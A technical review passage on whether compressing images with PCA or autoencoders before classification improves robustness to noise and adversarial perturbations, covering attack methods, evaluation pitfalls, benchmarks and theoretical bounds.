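# Dimensionality reduction before classification as a source of noise robustness: PCA, contractive autoencoders and variational autoencoders

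## Compressing an image before classifying it, and how robustness is measured

Dimensionality reduction replaces a long list of numbers with a shorter one that keeps most of the information. In image classification, a front end often compresses the picture into a short vector, called the latent code, and a classifier then assigns the picture to a category using only that vector. This saves computation and may also make decisions steadier, because a disturbance that the front end discards never reaches the classifier.

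Robustness became an active research subject after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). A person may see no difference between the altered image and the original. Researchers have since proposed many defenses, but stronger attacks have defeated a good number of them.

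The case for compressing an image before classifying it relies on two of the general assumptions that *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists as useful for learning good representations. The first is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs should mostly get similar outputs. The second is that real data lie near surfaces of much lower dimension than the space that contains them. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, *PCAE* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes estimates of only 11 to 13 dimensions. If that is roughly right, most of the directions in which the pixels can change lead away from anything a pen would draw, and the compression step can ignore them. This does not establish whether an attacker needs those directions.

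### One digit, from pixels to decision

A handwritten 7 can be stored as a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. Each pixel is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so the image is a list $x$ of 784 numbers. In this example, the front end turns $x$ into a code $z$ of 40 numbers. A small neural network then turns $z$ into ten scores, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the highest score. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, use a network of this sort, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. They keep 100 to 200 coordinates, while Zhan and colleagues use 24 for their digit codes, so 40 is between the two.

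Principal component analysis (PCA) builds the front end from the directions in pixel space along which the training images differ most. One computes the mean image $\mu$, subtracts it from every training image, forms the 784 by 784 covariance matrix, and keeps the 40 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These are mutually perpendicular directions of unit length. Stacked as rows, they make a matrix $W$ of size 40 by 784 with $WW^\top = I$. The code and the picture rebuilt from it are

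$$z = W(x-\mu), \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + W^\top z = \mu + W^\top W(x-\mu).$$

The matrix $W^\top W$ is a projection that keeps the part of $x-\mu$ in the span of the 40 directions and deletes the rest. No other linear projection to 40 dimensions reconstructs the training images with a smaller total squared error. But PCA does not use the labels, so a stroke that separates 4s from 9s but varies little over the whole collection can end up in the deleted part.

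An autoencoder does the same job with two neural networks. An encoder $A$ maps the image to a code, a decoder $B$ maps the code back to an image, and training adjusts both to make the average of $\|x - B(A(x))\|^2$ small. Without a narrow middle layer, called the bottleneck, or some other constraint, the networks could learn to copy the input. PCA is the linear case. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) describe a linear autoencoder as reaching the same latent representation as PCA, but Zhan and colleagues state more exactly that for centred data the best linear encoder is $QW$, where $Q$ can be any invertible 40 by 40 matrix, and the decoder undoes $Q$. The choice of $Q$ does not affect the rebuilt images, but it does change the codes, and it can stretch some coordinates a hundredfold, along with any disturbance in them. A good reconstruction therefore does not show how far the code moves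 when the image changes a little.

The contractive autoencoder's training objective includes a penalty that grows with how much the code changes when pixel values change slightly. The reconstruction term counteracts this penalty, because the decoder needs different codes to rebuild different images. As Bank and colleagues describe it, the code should keep the variation needed to reconstruct the image and suppress the rest.

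A variational autoencoder (VAE) maps each image to a probability distribution over codes. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every latent coordinate, and the system draws $z$ at random from the corresponding normal distribution. Training penalizes the encoder when that distribution differs from a standard normal one, and a multiplier, called the KL weight or beta, scales the penalty. Because the decoder must reconstruct the image from any draw, nearby codes tend to represent similar images.

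### Where the classifier sits

The systems that researchers have tested under the label of compression differ in what the classifier receives and who trains the encoder.

In the simplest arrangement, the classifier takes the code as its input. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, choose a linear map from the training data, apply it to all training images, train a new classifier on the result, and apply the same map to every later image. They argue that this separate step is useful even though the first layer of a neural network is also a linear map and could learn the same projection, because ordinary training does not optimise for robustness and so does not favour that projection. The arrangement also works with nonlinear encoders. Kundu, Kanjilal and Uysal (2026), in *Robust Learning under Non-Gaussian Noise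 with Adaptive Log-Correntropy Loss*, use it with autoencoder features of noisy images.

Other systems decode the code into a full image and pass it to a classifier built for ordinary images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write such systems as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is a preprocessor whose output stays close to its input. A practical advantage is that an existing classifier $f$ can be used without retraining. But the rebuilt image contains no more information about the input than the 40 numbers in the code, and $f$ is still as sensitive as before to any changes in the decoder's output.

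Bank and colleagues describe two ways to train the encoder and classifier together. In one, the encoder first learns from unlabelled images, and its weights are then adjusted along with the classifier's. In the other, a single encoder feeds both a decoder and a classifier, and training minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the reconstruction loss. In both cases the labels influence the code. If a jointly trained system is more robust to noise than a plain classifier, the improvement may therefore come from the training objective rather than the compression, and an experiment has to separate the two.

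### Random noise, corruptions and worst cases

Random noise does not depend on the classifier. Usually, an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to each pixel. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) bases a measure of robustness on $\sigma$ and lists its extension to variational autoencoders as ongoing research. Normal noise is a mild assumption, since a faulty sensor can also produce rare but very large errors. Kundu and colleagues therefore test with heavy-tailed and impulsive noise.

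Common corruptions imitate defects in real photographs, such as blur, fog, poor contrast and file compression. Like independent pixel noise, they don't depend on the classifier, but they change neighbouring pixels together, so a front end that averages away independent noise may fail to remove them.

A worst-case perturbation is a small change $\delta$ that someone has chosen to cause an error. "Small" requires a ruler, and two are standard:

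$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows every pixel of the digit to change by up to a tenth of the full range. If all 784 pixels change by 0.1, the L2 length of the change is $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. An L2 limit of 2.8 permits that change, but it also permits turning seven pixels from black to white with the rest unchanged. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ also has an L2 length of about 2.8, but its direction is random, whereas an attacker picks the direction in which the smallest change causes a misclassification.

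The size of a perturbation means little without its norm and scale. Steunou and colleagues test both norms over the same range, 0.01 to 0.20. In L-infinity, 0.20 is a large perturbation because every pixel can change by that much. In L2, 0.20 spread evenly over a digit changes each pixel by only 0.007, which most classifiers should withstand. Athalye and colleagues divide by the number of pixels before reporting L2 distances, so their figures are on a third scale. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9. An L-infinity limit of 0.5 allows any image to be turned into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess.

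Random tests cannot replace worst-case tests. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random draws, a test with a million draws has just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it immediately.

### How an attack works, and what the attacker knows

Finding the worst perturbation exactly is usually intractable, so attacks follow the gradient. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the scores fit the true label $y$, and its gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The one-step attack known as the fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full allowance in the harmful direction:

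$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell).$$

For an L2 limit, the corresponding step is $\varepsilon\,\nabla_x \ell / \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2$. Both formulas treat the classifier as linear between $x$ and $x'$. Iterated attacks drop that assumption. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the limit, then repeatedly computes the gradient, takes a short step, and moves the image back within the limit if it has left. Steunou and colleagues take 40 steps of length $\varepsilon/4$. A one-step attack alone is a weak test, and Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it.

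An attack's success against a system with a front end depends heavily on which system the attacker used to compute the gradient. An unaware attacker computes the perturbation against a classifier without the front end, then submits the altered image to the system that has one. Bhagoji and colleagues call this "classifier mismatch". It can succeed because perturbations often transfer between models, but the attack does not target the directions that the front end keeps. An informed attacker differentiates through both the front end and the classifier. For a PCA front end, this only requires multiplying the gradient with respect to the code by $W^\top$ to get the gradient with respect to the pixels. NIST classifies such attacks as white-box, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the system and can adapt to any defence in it. Attackers who can only submit images and read the returned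 scores or labels fall between these two cases.

Only tests against informed attacks count as evidence of robustness. *DRIFT* (2025) reports results against both informed and unaware attackers, and treats the results against unaware attackers as an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues consider a test against attacks that ignore the defence to be "of very limited utility". They follow a principle from cryptography that a method's safety should not depend on secrecy, because a method in use seldom stays secret.

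### When gradients mislead

Even an informed attack can fail against a classifier that is not robust. In gradient masking, the gradients are useless to the attacker, but misclassified inputs remain as close to the original images as before. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes: some operations, such as rounding, have no usable derivative; long chains of computation can make the gradient vanish or explode; and random components make it differ from one run to the next. Seven of the nine defences in their 2018 case study depended on such effects.

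None of this applies to PCA, because a fixed matrix passes gradients through cleanly. Contractive encoders need more care because their penalty shrinks the derivatives that an attack follows. A tiny derivative at one image may mean that the code barely changes for some distance around it, or only that the encoder's units have saturated at that point and the code changes much more a short distance away.

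Variational encoders are random by construction. If a fresh draw produces the code each time, then the loss gradient at one image is itself a random quantity, as *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) explains, and a single sample of it may point almost anywhere. The remedy is to average over $n$ draws at every step of the attack,

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x\, \ell\big(h(x;\xi_k),\,y\big),$$

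where $h$ is the whole system and $\xi_k$ the random numbers of the $k$-th draw. The sampling error falls with the square root of $n$, so a hundred draws reduce it tenfold. The accuracy score needs averaging over draws too. Alternatively, one can give the classifier the mean of the cloud, which removes the randomness altogether, and a paper has to make plain which of the two it tested.

Signs of gradient masking include one-step attacks beating iterated ones, gradient-free attacks beating gradient-based ones, random search finding errors that gradient attacks missed, and a larger perturbation limit producing no more successes. An attack with no perturbation limit should always succeed, and if it does not, the attack is flawed. A defense can pass these checks and still mask its gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False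 Sense of Security* with a counterexample among networks that inject noise. For randomized systems, Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the random numbers at one value and repeating the attack. If the attack still fails, it was probably broken from the start.

### The benchmarks

Most experiments on compression use small images. MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the official split that *Probabilistic image generation conditioned on an optical latent code* (2026) still follows. It suits careful comparison because a laptop can train dozens of variants, but it makes almost any method look better than it is. Most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding each pixel to the nearer extreme undoes much of an L-infinity attack. MNIST is also easy to compress. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics*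 (2026) attributes the narrowing gap between PCA and autoencoders at larger code sizes to the simplicity of the digits. Fashion-MNIST has the same split and image size but, as *ELVAE* (2026) notes, replaces the digits with ten classes of clothing. Shirts and coats are harder to tell apart than digits, so a code that discards too much information lowers clean accuracy sooner.

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each, in ten classes. Objects appear against varied backgrounds, and much of the pixel variance has nothing to do with the class, so the dataset is a hard test for a front end that chooses directions by variance. Some papers use an easier version. Steunou and colleagues, for example, use only airplanes and frogs, in greyscale, where guessing scores 50%. SVHN consists of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Its classes are digits,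 as in MNIST, but its images have natural lighting and clutter, so it helps show whether a finding about digits depends on MNIST's clean black background. CelebA contains celebrity faces with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling". VAE researchers favour it because faces vary smoothly, and it can show whether an attack moves the code of a larger, more detailed image, but accuracy on a facial attribute is hard to compare with accuracy over ten classes.

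Corrupted test sets such as MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C contain existing test images altered by blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, scores a model on such sets by averaging its accuracy over corruption types and severities. This average can hide large differences between corruption types. For example, compressing images first may raise accuracy on pixel noise but lower it by as much on fog.

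### Two numbers, reported together

Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test images that the system classifies correctly. Accuracy at perturbation size $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images for which $h(x+\delta) = y$ for every perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. It equals clean accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0$ and can fall but not rise as $\varepsilon$ grows. For random noise, the corresponding measure is the average accuracy over many noise draws at a stated $\sigma$.

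Neither number is informative alone. A program that answers "1" to every picture is immune to all perturbations, but it is right on only about 11% of the MNIST test set. Compression can cause a milder version of this failure, since a code of two or three numbers may barely change under noise but also barely distinguish the digits. The drop from clean to disturbed accuracy is also a poor summary, because a bad classifier has less accuracy to lose. NIST describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, and current practice takes it into account. For example, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports clean, corrupted and adversarial accuracy. It holds the perturbation limits equal across the methods it compares and uses AutoAttack, a standardised attack with no settings to tune, as its main test.

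Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ until accuracy reaches zero, which reveals whether a limit was chosen to make the model look robust and whether the attack has stalled. Any attack finds only some of the harmful perturbations, so the measured accuracy is still an upper bound on the true accuracy under perturbation, and a lower bound requires a proof.

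## What a linear projection can and cannot remove

A PCA front end with 40 components deletes the part of an image that lies in the other 744 directions, and it deletes the same part of any disturbance. For Gaussian noise the saving is easy to calculate. Let $\eta$ be a list of 784 independent normal draws with standard deviation $s$. Its expected squared length is $784s^2$, and with so many draws the actual length seldom strays far from $\sqrt{784}\,s = 28s$. The code of the noisy image is

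$$W(x+\eta-\mu) = W(x-\mu) + W\eta.$$

Because $WW^\top = I$, the projected noise $W\eta$ has covariance $s^2I$. Each of the 40 coordinates still has noise of standard deviation $s$, but the total length of the noise is smaller, about $\sqrt{40}\,s$, because there are fewer coordinates. With $s = 0.3$, projection reduces this length from 8.4 to 1.9.

The projection removes far less of the image than of the noise. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 86 components hold 90% of the variance of the MNIST digits. These components retain only 11% of the noise's squared length. Bhagoji and colleagues found that keeping 99% of the variance takes 331 components, which retain 42% of the noise. In CIFAR-10, 98 of 3,072 components hold 90% of the variance and retain about 3% of the noise.

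All of this assumes isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction. If the noise has covariance $\Sigma$, its expected squared length after projection is the trace of $W\Sigma W^\top$, which can be nearly as large as it was before projection. Blur and contrast changes, for example, tend to fall more in the directions that PCA keeps.

### Shorter noise and steadier decisions

Less noise in the code does not by itself make the decision steadier. Take two classes and a linear score

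$$g(x) = u^\top W(x-\mu) + b,$$

where a positive value means one class and a negative value the other. Noise changes the score by $u^\top W\eta$, a normal variable with standard deviation $s\|W^\top u\|_2$. Now compare a classifier that reads the raw pixels and happens to use the weights $w = W^\top u$. It gives every image, clean or noisy, the same score as the classifier behind the projection. The noise that PCA deleted was perpendicular to $w$ and had never affected the score.

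For an image with score $m > 0$, noise flips the decision with probability $\Phi(-m/(s\|w\|_2))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number of pixels does not appear in this formula, so a projection can help a linear classifier only by changing the weights learned in training.

Bhagoji and colleagues give a reason to expect such a change. A component with variance $\lambda$ typically moves the classifier's score by its weight times $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so it needs a weight of order $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ to have as much influence as the others. A classifier can therefore use the information in a low-variance direction only by giving it a large weight, which also amplifies any disturbance there. They checked this on a linear support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes) trained on MNIST. Many of its largest weights were on components with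 very little variance, and weights tended to fall as variance rose. The first component was an exception. It had the largest weight because it lines up closely with the difference between the class means. When they retrained the classifier on the leading components alone, most of the relation between variance and weight disappeared.

### An example with two directions

Suppose images vary in only two directions and come from two equally common classes. Along the first direction, the class means are at $+2$ and $-2$, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Along the second, they are at $+0.2$ and $-0.2$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two directions separate the classes equally well, because each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint. However, the total variance is 5 along the first direction and 0.05 along the second.

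The best linear rule divides each mean by the within-class variance, which gives weights of $2/1 = 2$ and $0.2/0.01 = 20$. The variances differ by a factor of 100 and the weights by a factor of 10, as expected from the $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ argument. A typical positive example scores $2 \times 2 + 20 \times 0.2 = 8$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$, so the rule classifies 99.8% of clean images correctly.

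PCA with one component keeps a direction within five degrees of the first axis, close enough to treat the two as the same. A classifier retrained on that coordinate has a weight of 2, a typical score of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The table compares the two rules under Gaussian noise with $s = 0.3$ and under an informed attack with an L2 limit of 0.4. The last column adds a rule that uses both directions but is trained on noisy images.

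| | Both directions | First direction only | Both directions, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.8% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Random noise | 88.5% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Informed attack | 49.4% | 94.5% | 94.7% |

The projection lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy under noise by almost nine. Noise of 0.3 per direction adds a spread of $0.3 \times 20.1 = 6.0$ to the first rule's score, where 20.1 is the length of the weight vector $(2, 20)$, but only 0.6 to the second rule's. The attack shifts the scores by 8.0 and 0.8 respectively. An attacker who does not know about the projection computes the perturbation against the first rule. This does even less damage to the projected system, because almost all of the perturbation lies along the second axis, which the projection removes, and accuracy stays at 97.5%.

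In the last column, the classifier trained on noisy images beats the PCA projection in every row. The noise adds $s^2 = 0.09$ to the variance in both directions, so the best weights become $2/1.09 = 1.8$ and $0.2/0.10 = 2$. The low-variance direction keeps a modest weight, whereas PCA gives it none. If an experiment compares a PCA system only with a classifier trained on clean pixels, a gain that seems to come from compression may also be available from the simpler step of training on noisy images.

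### Bounds for worst-case perturbations

For a linear classifier one can calculate the smallest harmful perturbation exactly. Call the margin $m$ the amount by which the chosen class outscores its rival, and let $u$ be the difference between their weight vectors. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $u^\top W\delta$, and two standard inequalities limit that change:

$$|u^\top W\delta| \le \|W^\top u\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2, \qquad |u^\top W\delta| \le \|W^\top u\|_1\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

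The L1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The decision cannot change while

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|_2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty < \frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|_1}.$$

If we ignore the constraint that pixels stay between 0 and 1, an attacker can reach both limits with a single gradient step, because the gradient of the margin is $W^\top u$ at every input. With ten classes, the attacker computes the ratio for each of the nine other classes and takes the smallest, which may not belong to the class with the second-highest score.

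The projection leaves the L2 norm of the weights unchanged, because $\|W^\top u\|_2 = \|u\|_2$, but the L1 norm depends on how many pixels each direction involves. A vector of unit L2 length has an L1 norm of 28 if it is spread evenly over 784 pixels and 3.2 if it is spread evenly over ten. With a margin of 4 and $\|u\|_2 = 2$, the image's L2 distance from an error is 2. Its L-infinity distance is 0.07 if the weights are spread evenly over all 784 pixels and 0.63 if they are spread evenly over ten. Ordinary principal components usually involve every pixel that varies. Sparse PCA uses only a few pixels per direction, so it can lower the L1 norm.

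A nonlinear classifier has no single weight vector, but its Lipschitz constant can take that role. Let $F(z)$ be the margin as a function of the code, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which a change in $z$ can be multiplied in $F$. Then

$$|F(z+W\delta)-F(z)| \le L\,\|W\delta\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

and no perturbation shorter than $m/L$ can change the decision. Because an L-infinity change of $\varepsilon$ has an L2 length of at most $28\varepsilon$, the decision is also safe for $\varepsilon < m/(28L)$. The projection enters only through $\|W\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2$. It never lengthens a perturbation, but it leaves any perturbation inside the kept subspace at full length, so the guarantee depends entirely on the classifier that follows.

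That guarantee is usually weak. The simplest upper limit on $L$ is the product of the largest stretch in each layer. If three layers each stretch by at most 3, the scores can change at most 27 times as fast as the code, and the difference between two scores at most $27\sqrt{2} \approx 38$ times as fast, so a margin of 10 guarantees a radius of 0.26. The true distance to an error may be many times larger, because an input may not undergo the largest stretch in every layer. Smoothing methods, which deliberately add noise, can give guarantees without an estimate of $L$.

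### Class information in the deleted directions

PCA ignores the labels, so it can discard the direction that separates the classes. If both classes in the two-direction example had the same mean along the first axis, PCA would still keep that axis, and accuracy would fall to 50%, which is chance. A classifier that used the second axis would be right 97.7% of the time, but a typical image would lie only 0.2 from the boundary, so a small perturbation could change the prediction. No front end could increase that distance without losing accuracy, because the class means are only 0.4 apart.

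Only testing can show whether a given dataset resembles the first version of the example or this one. The answer can differ between pairs of classes, since a 0 and a 1 differ much more in overall shape than a 4 and a 9 do. Bhagoji and colleagues caution that, for a fixed set of images, some linear transformation will lead training to almost any classifier that does better than chance, so anyone searching for a better linear map has to choose it by a stated rule.

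### Whitening

Many PCA routines can whiten the code by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so that all have variance 1. This can improve the numerical behaviour of training, but it works against robustness. Pixel noise of standard deviation $s$ becomes noise of standard deviation $s/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ in coordinate $i$. If the fortieth component has a hundredth of the variance of the first, whitening magnifies a disturbance along the fortieth ten times as much as one along the first. In the composition bound, the safe radius shrinks from $m/L$ to $m\sqrt{\lambda_{40}}/L$.

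A classifier could of course learn small weights on the magnified coordinates and undo the whitening. Whether it does so depends on what training penalises. A support vector machine minimises its errors plus half the squared length of its weight vector. Bhagoji and colleagues show that multiplying the data by an invertible matrix $B$ leaves the error term alone and changes only this penalty. If $v$ is the weight vector on the transformed data, the effective weights on the original data are $w = B^\top v$, and the penalty becomes

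$$\tfrac12\|v\|_2^2 = \tfrac12\, w^\top (B^\top B)^{-1} w.$$

If $w_i$ is the weight on principal component $i$, the penalty is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ for unchanged data and $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i w_i^2$ for whitened data. In the example, the weights 2 and 20 add terms of 4 and 400 to the sum without whitening. With whitening, both terms are 20, so relying on the fragile direction no longer adds more to the penalty than relying on the other direction.

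Bhagoji and colleagues also propose the reverse, "anti-whitening", which multiplies each coordinate by $\lambda_i^{c/2}$ for some $c > 0$ and makes the penalty half of $\sum_i w_i^2/\lambda_i^{c}$. With $c = 1$ the terms become 0.8 and 8,000. Plain PCA is the extreme case, with an infinite penalty on the deleted directions and the ordinary penalty on the kept ones. Anti-whitening penalizes the low-variance directions more heavily but still lets the classifier use them, so it is more like training with noise than like a cut-off.

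The derivation covers support vector machines. Bhagoji and colleagues apply the same intuition to neural networks without a proof, and they note that the usual weight penalties do not act on a network in this way. A linear autoencoder's code can have the same fault as a whitened code, because training does not fix the scale of each coordinate.

### Perturbations inside the kept subspace

An informed attacker's best perturbation lies wholly within the span of $W$, so the projection removes none of it. Confining the attacker to 40 directions out of 784 could still make the search harder. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured this effect for random subspaces in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They ran projected gradient descent on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, allowing changes only in a random subspace of dimension $k$ out of $n$.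 Success depended only on $\varepsilon\sqrt{k/n}$ for L2 limits and on $\varepsilon k/n$ for L-infinity limits. By that rule, an attacker confined to 40 random directions would need an L2 limit 4.4 times as large as an unconfined attacker's, or an L-infinity limit almost 20 times as large.

A PCA front end does not provide this advantage. Godfrey and colleagues derive the rule from a linear classifier, where a random subspace contains on average only a share $k/n$ of the weight vector's squared length. When a classifier receives only the PCA code as input, all of its weights lie in the kept subspace, and the attacker has access to all of them.

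What the projection does take away is an attack through directions in which the data hardly vary. Melamed and colleagues show how ordinary training leaves such directions open. They consider a two-layer network with $d$ inputs whose training images all lie in a linear subspace, with $\ell$ directions perpendicular to it. Every gradient step adds multiples of training images to the first-layer weights, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace never changes from its random starting value. With high probability the output then has a gradient in those directions of at least

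$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

where $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active. For 784 inputs, 744 unused directions and half the units active, that comes to 0.49 for every unit of L2 length. They also prove that a single direction flips the decision on many images, but the proof needs $\ell$ to exceed a multiple of the network's width, and 744 unused directions allow only two or three hidden units. For networks of realistic size the evidence comes from their experiments.

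In one experiment, researchers projected MNIST onto 32 principal components, kept the images in the 784-dimensional pixel space, and trained a three-layer network on them. They then attacked 200 images inside the 32-dimensional subspace, perpendicular to it, and without restriction. When the first layer started from smaller random weights, perpendicular and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations to cause errors, but attacks inside the subspace were almost unaffected. A classifier that reads a 32-number code has no weights for the perpendicular directions, so it should also be more robust to perpendicular and unrestricted attacks but remain exposed to attacks inside the subspace. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each training step, also reduces the perpendicular weights, so it is an alternative to compression here.

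*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) argues that leftover weights cannot be the main cause. If training runs to convergence, the trained weights keep growing and the leftover ones become negligible by comparison. In the paper's model, each cluster of data also has a small random offset outside the subspace, and the network learns to use these offsets because they help identify the cluster. The paper derives upper limits on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation. As the number of extra dimensions grows, the L-infinity size of the smallest harmful perturbation outside the subspace goes to zero, while the size of the smallest one inside stays bounded by a constant. In L2 the two sizes are comparable, and the one inside may be slightly smaller.

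If this carries over to real images, a projection should help more against L-infinity attacks than against L2 attacks. But in Haldar and colleagues' simulations, the L-infinity size inside the subspace also fell towards zero, which they attribute to building the subspace from random vectors that involve every coordinate. The margin bound gives the same result, because a weight vector spread over more pixels has a larger L1 norm. Principal components of images are also spread over many pixels, so the simulation may be a better guide to PCA than the theorem is.

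### Does vulnerability grow with the number of pixels?

A broader argument for compression is that high dimension itself causes adversarial vulnerability. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest version that does not depend on the data. Designers usually initialize a network with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals keep a steady size from layer to layer. A unit with $d$ inputs then has weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. Random noise of size $\varepsilon$ per pixel changes the unit's output by about $\varepsilon$, because the contributions mostly cancel. An attacker can choose the sign of each pixel's change so that the contributions add up, and the output then changes by order $d \times \varepsilon/\sqrt{d} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$.

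They prove that this growth holds for a wide range of networks, whatever their layout, before training. The proof assumes that weights have mean zero and the variance just described, different weights are uncorrelated, each hidden unit is inactive half the time regardless of the weights, and all pixels have equivalent connections to the output. Training breaks these assumptions, so they also tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds no information. Accuracy stayed the same, while the L1 norm of the loss gradient grew with $\sqrt{d}$ and vulnerability rose.

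In the theory, vulnerability depends on the number of quantities the attacker may alter. The attacker changes the 784 pixels rather than the 40 numbers in the code, so the theory does not support the conclusion that the projection cuts vulnerability by a factor of $\sqrt{784/40} = 4.4$. At the start of training, the L2 norm of the gradient with respect to the code does not depend on the number of inputs. Multiplying this gradient by $W^\top$ preserves its L2 norm and spreads it over the pixels, where its L1 norm can again be up to 28 times its L2 norm.

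Whether vulnerability grows with input dimension also depends on how the perturbation is measured. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the L2 limit grow with $\sqrt{d}$, which keeps the change per pixel constant. At a fixed L2 limit, their theorem predicts no growth in vulnerability. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on three sets of photographs and generated images, at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They found that attacks became easier as resolution rose, measured by the mean squared change per pixel. For a classifier built on a pretrained image encoder and trained to recognise vegetable seeds, the change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold, from $1.74 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.73 \times 10^{-7}$. But the number of inputs rose 39-fold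 over the same range, so the L2 length of the required perturbation roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.29.

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, weakens the link with dimension. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, enough of it removed the dependence on image size, as if the network had first shrunk the enlarged images back to 32 pixels a side. On real photographs of 256 pixels a side, adversarial training on the full images gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than the same training on reduced copies. Downsampling is a linear projection, though not the one PCA would choose, so this is direct evidence that discarding dimensions can worsen that balance. By contrast, the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that robustness learned on training images carries over less well to new ones as dimension rises, unless an L1 limit constrains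 the weights.

Other theories put the blame on the geometry of the data. In one theorem, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate from work by Shafahi and colleagues, an image from a given class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Here $U$ is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube of possible images. The result holds for any classifier that assigns the class less than half of the cube, but it is informative only if $U$ is moderate, meaning the class is spread thinly over the cube. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected that image classes are not spread thinly, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and become more so at higher resolution. To measure this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around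 each class along its principal components, and found that the box's volume shrank at least exponentially with the number of inputs. Such small volumes imply densities so high that the bound on the probability falls below zero, which makes it uninformative for real images. Their estimate needed at least 30,000 images per class, which they produced by rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals, but a moderate error in the volume would not make the bound informative. They leave open whether the trend in their networks comes from the data or from the architecture.

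### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data really vary near a given point, and PCA may leave it almost unchanged while cutting the number of coordinates. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, prove a result for classifiers that give an image the label of its nearest training example. Take the $k$-th nearest example, which may belong to another class, and move the image in a straight line towards it. In a very large dataset that example becomes the nearest one once the image has covered a fraction

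$$1-(2k)^{-2/D}$$

of the distance, where $D$ is the local intrinsic dimension. The theorem applies when the fraction is below one half. For $k = 100$ it is 0.41 when $D$ is 20 and 0.10 when $D$ is 100.

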